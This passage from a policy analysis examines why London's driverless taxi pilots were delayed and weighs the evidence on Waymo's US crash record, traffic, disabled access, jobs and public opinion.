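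Waymo could presumably have opened a supervised private hire service too, if it had obtained the licences, but it had less reason to than Wayve. It was already running driverless taxis in 14 American cities at the start of September, according to the Associated Press, so it did not need a small London minicab service to show that customers would pay for rides in its cars. The drawback of waiting is that Londoners' first ride in a self-driving taxi may now be in an Uber.

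### Baidu and Lyft's tests in Brent

In January, Uber and Lyft planned to join Waymo in launching London pilots that year, according to *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London* (Stonham, 2026). According to some reports at the time, Tesla also aimed to launch in June, but it did not.

Lyft is working with Baidu through Freenow, Lyft's taxi app. They began testing Baidu's Apollo Go cars in the north-west London borough of Brent on 28 July, with safety operators on board. They also demonstrated Baidu's RT6 vehicle in London on 22 October, according to EconoTimes.

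The companies now expect to offer public rides in 2027, but have not said whether those rides will be driverless. The date is much more credible if they use licensed drivers, because they could then follow Uber and Wayve's example, provided TfL approved the cars. Without drivers, they would need all the approvals that Waymo is still waiting for.

### How far the driverless applications have got

Popa reported in September that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process, let alone obtained a listing, a permit or TfL's consent.

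Wright found that none of the three groups had formally applied to DVSA by mid-October. On 1 November, EconoTimes still described Uber and Wayve's rides as supervised. Since then, no official or company appears to have announced a special order for a driverless taxi, a listing or a permit.

It is less clear how much work is happening in private. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses the car, and its process starts with private talks. A company could be some way into those talks, or even have formally applied to the VCA, without having sent DVSA anything.

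This might explain why Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told the Associated Press at the September launch that the process for getting approval to remove the driver was "still playing out", and it was unclear how long it would take. It could also explain why techUK referred to pending applications in July. But techUK thought the applications were waiting for TfL, which does not fit this explanation.

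### Was TfL to blame for the delay?

Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that driverless services had missed their dates because TfL had not produced its guidance on consent. Public statements support part of this account. In July, TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said "I do not think we are in a rush to get the guidelines out", according to Popa. techUK publicly asked for the guidance as early as possible, and in October the London Assembly noted that TfL had not given a timeframe.

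The companies wanted TfL's guidance sooner. But the claim that its lateness caused the delay comes from unnamed people, and the order of the approvals makes that doubtful. TfL gives its consent near the end of the process, and the VCA can assess a car without TfL's guidance. The missing guidance therefore does not explain why no company had completed the first stage by September.

The guidance may have slowed companies down indirectly, without TfL having to reject an application. Applying is expensive, and a company might put it off if it thought TfL would refuse the service or allow only a few cars. In August, Russell said she did not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation yet. Her committee has no power to decide, but her statement would not have encouraged companies to apply.

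Kersley spent two weeks interviewing current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers, and thought the Financial Times' explanation was too simple. He described infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party, and the limits of the technology.

There is little public evidence for the first two. TfL gave a confusing account of its powers in the spring, but that could have happened without any infighting. Russell, a Green politician, wants TfL to have more control, which is an open political disagreement. Neither shows that internal politics delayed an application. Kersley's insiders may well be right, but it is hard for anyone outside TfL to check.

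### Readiness and the time needed for assessment

Kersley's explanation is more convincing on the technology, at least for Wayve, which said it wanted to establish safety before removing its drivers. The evidence is weaker for Waymo, which opened driverless services in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of September, so it clearly knows how to launch in a new city.

But London is different from those cities. The Associated Press points to its narrow, congested streets, many rental bikes, and pedestrians who can legally cross almost anywhere. Khastgir said technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London". Waymo had been testing autonomous driving there only since April. If it had found serious problems, it would have had little reason to announce them, so this cause may have mattered more than the public record suggests.

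The simplest explanation for the missed September date is that the timetable was too short. DVSA began accepting permit applications on 22 May, so even a launch on 30 September would have left less than 19 weeks for the whole formal process. If TfL had used its full six weeks, the VCA and DVSA would have had less than 13 weeks for everything else, for a type of vehicle that neither had approved before. Companies could start talking to officials before May, and some of the work can overlap, but the timetable would have been tight even if TfL had published perfect guidance on the first day.

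This explanation doesn't depend on anonymous sources, and it accounts well for Waymo's September date. It doesn't explain as well why nobody had formally applied to DVSA almost five months after applications opened. More likely, the companies were still preparing their cars and evidence, and perhaps they did not want to pay for a full application before they knew what TfL would accept.

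## Does the evidence support the case for the pilots?

The case for the pilots is strongest on safety. Waymo's cars have driven far enough without drivers in American cities for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, and Waymo's rate is much lower. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Waymo, and a different company opened London's first service. There is much less evidence on traffic, disabled access and jobs, and some of it counts against driverless taxis.

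### Waymo's crash record in America

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around five American cities. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are roughly 3 and 58.

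The results for people outside the car matter most for a city like London. Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93, and nine that injured a cyclist, against 65.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that American regulators require, whoever was at fault. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then adds an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a federal study puts at 32% of all injury crashes.

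This allowance raises the human crash rate by almost half. Without it, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison of crashes in which an airbag went off has no such allowance and also shows 82% fewer.

The choice of human drivers makes a bigger difference, as Waymo's figures for each city show.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
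|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's own rate does not vary much, but its estimated rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the difference between a 71% reduction and a 90% one therefore comes from differences in the human rate.

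Waymo's researchers did this work, so the company is evaluating its own product. But they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the company's description of each reported crash involving a highly automated vehicle between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. After excluding incidents such as a parking barrier coming down on a car, they judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police.

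Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The two studies share Waymo's mileage data, but their agreement is reassuring because they handle unreported crashes quite differently.

They agree less about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might be the reason. Geography probably matters too, because Waymo drove mainly in the city, whereas the IIHS figure for human drivers also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. This may help explain why Waymo's estimate of the human injury crash rate in San Francisco is about five times as high as the IIHS's.

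It is hard to say which estimate is better. But even if we use the lower one and ignore unreported crashes, Waymo's latest injury crash rate in San Francisco is only about half the human rate. The size of its advantage there is uncertain, but only a large error would remove it.

Another reason for caution is that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which would lower Waymo's injury rate even if it drove no better than a person. But this can't explain why so few pedestrians and cyclists were hurt, and Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

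The IIHS result for cyclists was inconclusive because it included only three Waymo crashes. The true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's newer result covers more than five times the mileage and is much more encouraging, but it would be good for outside researchers to repeat it.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and safety equipment. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars does not seem to explain much of the difference.

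The London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) summarises sceptics' objections that comparisons between automated and human driving are misleading and that automated cars have not driven far enough to judge their safety. The second objection is now weak for injuries but still fair for deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so they would have had only about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because the numbers are too small.

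The first objection is partly right, because both studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including the bad ones. That comparison is right for judging whether Waymo would make today's roads safer, but it does not test the cars against Britain's standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The reductions are large enough that Waymo may well meet the British standard, but these figures cannot prove it.

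### Dangerous driving that ends without a crash

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already taken corrective action and accepted restrictions, but its cars kept driving into construction zones.

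Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026.

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, compared the ban with the company's safety figures. The two are consistent, because Waymo's analysis excludes freeways and crash statistics do not count near misses. A car that drives through a construction closure without touching anything has not crashed, even if it could easily have hit a worker.

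London has few motorways but many roadworks, so this weakness could matter there even at 20 mph, especially if every car in a fleet shared it. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

Other American incidents have been worse. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise then failed to report the crash fully to the federal regulator. Both companies' programmes closed. Federal investigators are now examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries.

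Nobody can judge from a few terrible crashes whether a company's cars are safer than human drivers, because human drivers have terrible crashes too. Nobody outside Cruise could work out its crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). British officials therefore have a good reason to publish the pilots' mileage alongside their crashes.

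### How far the American results apply to London

Jeff Tumlin was San Francisco's director of transportation when driverless cars arrived there. In evidence to the London Assembly, he questioned the companies' safety claims. The transport committee also heard that the cars could hesitate or make unexpected manoeuvres, and that they had not always dealt well with emergency services.

His doubts deserve attention because San Francisco, with its dense streets and many pedestrians, is probably the most like London of Waymo's large markets. The IIHS study also found the smallest clear improvement there. Even so, Waymo's rate of injury crashes in the city was about 76% below that of human drivers, according to the study's figures, although this is based on only five Waymo crashes. Tumlin's evidence is a good reason to look beyond crashes at how the cars affect a street, but it is not enough to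 dismiss the crash figures.

Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in five quite different places, which is the best argument that the results will carry over to London. London would be a bigger change than any of them, since the cars would drive on the left and face unfamiliar signs and junctions. Waymo's engineers can prepare for those differences, and its testing in London should show whether they have succeeded.

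Even if the cars drive just as well in London, the benefit would probably be smaller. British roads are much safer per mile than American ones, so there are fewer crashes to prevent. A similar effect appears within the US. Waymo's injury crash rate is slightly lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction compared with human drivers is smaller because the estimated rate for human drivers is much lower in Phoenix.

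A company could also have an excellent overall safety record even if its cars were worse at detecting some groups of people. The Assembly's June hearing discussed whether automated cars detect children as reliably as adults, and people of different ethnicities equally well. Siddartha Khastgir said regulators knew about the problem, according to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing. Assessors can test for it on a track without waiting for crashes.

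None of the American evidence shows how safe Wayve or Baidu is. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to companies other than Waymo. Wayve's system does not rely on detailed maps as Waymo's does, so there is little reason to assume it would have the same crash rate. Wayve will need its own evidence if it applies to remove its drivers.

### Whether driverless taxis would add to traffic

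The Mayor wants to cut London's traffic by 10% to 15% and have people make 80% of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London*. CILT UK's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* (2026) reported that more self-driving cars could directly conflict with that strategy.

*Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at TfL, told the Assembly that people were paying too much attention to safety and not enough to more important questions. Specialists at the same meeting doubted whether robotaxis would meet London's transport needs. Ableman has a point about the balance of the debate, since there is much more research on crashes than on those other questions.

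The closest evidence on how driverless taxis might affect traffic comes from ride-hailing companies such as Uber. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt et al., 2019) studied San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. Weekday delays grew by 62% over that period, and the paper estimated that they would have grown by 22% without ride-hailing. The effect might be smaller in London, which has a congestion charge and much better public transport. But the study is a reason not to assume that cheap cars booked through an app will take other cars off the road.

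Robotaxis also have to drive empty to reach the next customer or return to a depot. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample had nobody in them. This suggests that empty running was substantial, though the empty share of mileage may not have been half, since crashes are not a sample of miles.

Waymo and Freenow told the Assembly that they try to keep their cars busy and minimise empty miles, according to Open Council Network. They have a financial reason to do so, but short waits also attract customers, and those require spare cars nearby. Minicab companies face the same conflict, but a minicab driver who isn't earning anything can go home. An idle robotaxi costs its owner much less in electricity than an idle driver costs in wages, so the company can afford to keep more cars waiting.

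If the cars do not drive around between rides, they need somewhere to park. They also need to stop at both ends of each ride, often on streets where buses, cyclists and delivery vans need the same few metres of kerb. A company can program its cars not to stop in a bus lane, but then passengers may have to walk further, which is hardest for the disabled passengers the companies say they want to help.

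The companies mainly reply that shared vehicles could reduce traffic, and Waymo cites several studies that conclude this. That result depends on people sharing rides or giving up their own cars. Uber and Wayve's first London service offers private rides at ordinary prices, so it does little to encourage either. Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign told the Assembly that automated vehicles should replace unnecessary car journeys or work as shared shuttles in outer London. Those uses would fit the Mayor's strategy much better than more private rides in the centre.

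Extra traffic could also undo some of the safety benefit. Whether passengers would otherwise have travelled by car or by train therefore matters for safety as well as traffic. A robotaxi that replaces a journey in an ordinary car can drive about five times as far before it causes as many injury crashes, but even a short ride adds some risk to the streets if it replaces a Tube journey. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This arithmetic is wrong because the threshold depends on which journeys the robotaxis replace.

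### Who would find it easier to travel

Ministers say the vehicles could give more independence to people who cannot drive. Those people can already book a minicab in London, so the benefit to them depends on what a driverless car would do better.

Some passengers have good reason to want driverless taxis. A blind person with a guide dog would no longer have to worry about a driver refusing the dog, which is usually illegal but still happens. Other people might prefer to travel without a stranger, or find it easier to use a service that works the same way every time. If fares eventually fell, people on low incomes who can't drive would gain most, but there is no sign yet that fares will fall.

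Other passengers would lose a driver's help. Caroline Russell wrote in the transport committee's report that the vehicles on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible. The companies propose to run them with no driver to help passengers get in (London Assembly).

Navi Sunnia of the disability organisation Transport for All and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers gave evidence in June. They accepted that the technology could make some disabled people more independent, but only if companies designed the vehicles and the whole service for them from the start. They wanted automatic ramps, handholds, and fixings to secure mobility aids. They also wanted disabled people to take part in design and testing, according to Open Council Network.

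The companies could do all of this, since an automatic ramp is no harder to engineer than a self-driving car. But a converted production car is quicker and cheaper to put into service, and the permit rules don't require a ramp.

Robotaxis could make travel harder for wheelchair users, even if they helped many blind passengers. London's black cabs all take wheelchairs. If robotaxis that don't take wheelchairs won many of the black cabs' other customers, more cab drivers might leave the trade, and wheelchair users would have fewer vehicles to choose from.

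### Jobs and growth

Alongside its forecast of 38,000 jobs, the government said in June 2025 that self-driving vehicles could add £42 billion to the economy by 2035. The £42 billion appears to come from a market forecast the government published in 2021, which put British sales of connected and automated vehicles at £41.7 billion in 2035.

The forecast could be accurate about sales and still greatly overstate the benefit to Britain, because spending on self-driving cars can replace spending on ordinary ones. If someone buys a self-driving car for £40,000 instead of an ordinary one for £35,000, the market for self-driving cars grows by £40,000, but the buyer has spent only £5,000 more. Some of that money may also go to manufacturers abroad.

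Other forecasts vary widely. The London Assembly's (2026) call for evidence cited both an industry forecast of £66 billion by 2040 and a newspaper article warning of a million job losses. Both cover far more than taxis in London, so neither helps much in deciding whether to allow 50 driverless taxis there.

BusinessLDN (2026) argues more generally that automated vehicles could bring investment to London and improve its connections and productivity. That is plausible, and a successful service at home could help Wayve sell its software abroad. But much of the productivity gain would come from carrying passengers without paying drivers, so the companies cannot promise investors that saving and also assure drivers that their jobs are secure.

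Private hire drivers told the Assembly that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. The companies replied that driverless cars would at first add to the supply of rides, and would create new jobs in maintenance and remote support. Danny O'Gorman of Freenow described a mixed service in which the cars would help meet demand at busy times.

This is probably true for the first few years, but San Francisco shows how quickly that could change. Waymo opened to the public there in 2022, and by 2025 it had an estimated quarter of the city's ride-hailing trips. If driverless cars took a quarter of the work from the 120,000 or more drivers TfL licenses, the loss would be equivalent to about 30,000 jobs. The real loss might be much smaller, because some of Waymo's passengers would not otherwise have taken a ride. Still, this rough figure for London alone is not far below the 38,000 jobs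 the government forecasts for the whole country.

The new jobs would also go to different people. A 58-year-old minicab driver who owes money on his car is unlikely to become a software engineer, although he might be good at helping passengers from a control room. Black-cab drivers have more to lose in one way, because they spent years learning London's streets for a licence that would be worth less. The committee wants TfL to seek a fair transition for private hire drivers and money to pay for it. At the June hearing, someone raised the idea of a retraining fund that the companies would pay into. Such a fund would be easier to agree on now, before the companies have large fleets and a reason to resist it.

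None of this is a strong argument against a small pilot, which would put hardly anyone out of work. It also isn't a good reason to keep paying people to drive forever if machines can do it more safely and cheaply. But the government has published a forecast of the jobs it hopes to gain, and it should also estimate how many drivers would lose their jobs.

### What Londoners think

YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners about driverless taxis in June 2026 and found 42% opposed and 29% in favour. Almost as many were undecided or indifferent as were in favour. The gap between opposition and support is too large to be explained by sampling error in a poll of this size.

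Another survey, of more than 2,000 UK adults by the car data firm HPI, was less favourable. It found that 79% of Londoners would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable travelling in one. The London Assembly notes that Londoners were still more trusting than people in any other part of the country. HPI apparently divided respondents into those who would and those who wouldn't, so the 79% may include many people who were merely unsure.

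Wayve has had 140,000 Londoners sign up for a ride in a car with a driver in it. That shows many people are curious, but London has about nine million people, and most of them could still be doubtful.

Opposition does not show that the cars are dangerous, and people often distrust a new technology until they have used it. But people who never ride in a robotaxi will still have to cross the road in front of one, so they have a reasonable claim to be consulted. Good ratings from passengers would not show that these people were satisfied.

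### What a small pilot could find out

A pilot of 50 cars could not settle whether they are safer than human drivers. Suppose each car drove 50,000 miles a year, and that both the cars and London's human drivers had the same injury crash rates as in Phoenix. The cars would average one or two injury crashes a year, while human drivers would average about five over the same distance. But in about one year out of six, the cars would have three or more by chance, and newspapers would probably call that a failure.

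Officials would learn more from everyday events than from crashes. In a year in London, the cars would pass thousands of roadworks, ambulances and badly parked vans. If the cars often blocked buses or entered closed lanes, officials would find out long before anyone could calculate a reliable crash rate, provided companies reported these incidents honestly.

A pilot could also answer many of the questions about passengers. Waymo was providing about 500,000 rides a week in America with just over 3,000 cars, according to figures the London Assembly quotes. At that rate, 50 cars would provide about 8,000 a week. That is plenty to find out whether blind passengers can locate the car, how long people wait when they call for help, and how often someone needs assistance that the service can't give. But a pilot could not show how well a driverless car serves wheelchair users unless some of the cars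 could carry them.

Fifty cars would have no measurable effect on London's traffic, but the company could record how many miles they drove empty and where they stopped. It could also ask passengers how they would have travelled otherwise. If most said they would have taken the bus, TfL would have good reason to worry about a fleet of 5,000. But people's habits might change once the cars were cheaper and easier to find, so a small pilot could give only a rough idea of how a large fleet would affect traffic.

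A pilot would provide very little evidence about jobs, because the effect on drivers depends on how large the fleets become and what fares they charge. If a pilot loses money on every ride, its fares can't show what a profitable service would charge.

Uber and Wayve's present service can answer some of the traffic questions and give Wayve useful evidence about its software. It can't show how passengers manage alone, because there is always a driver to help them. To find that out, somebody has to run a car without a driver, and DfT has to collect data beyond the number of organisations and vehicles taking part.
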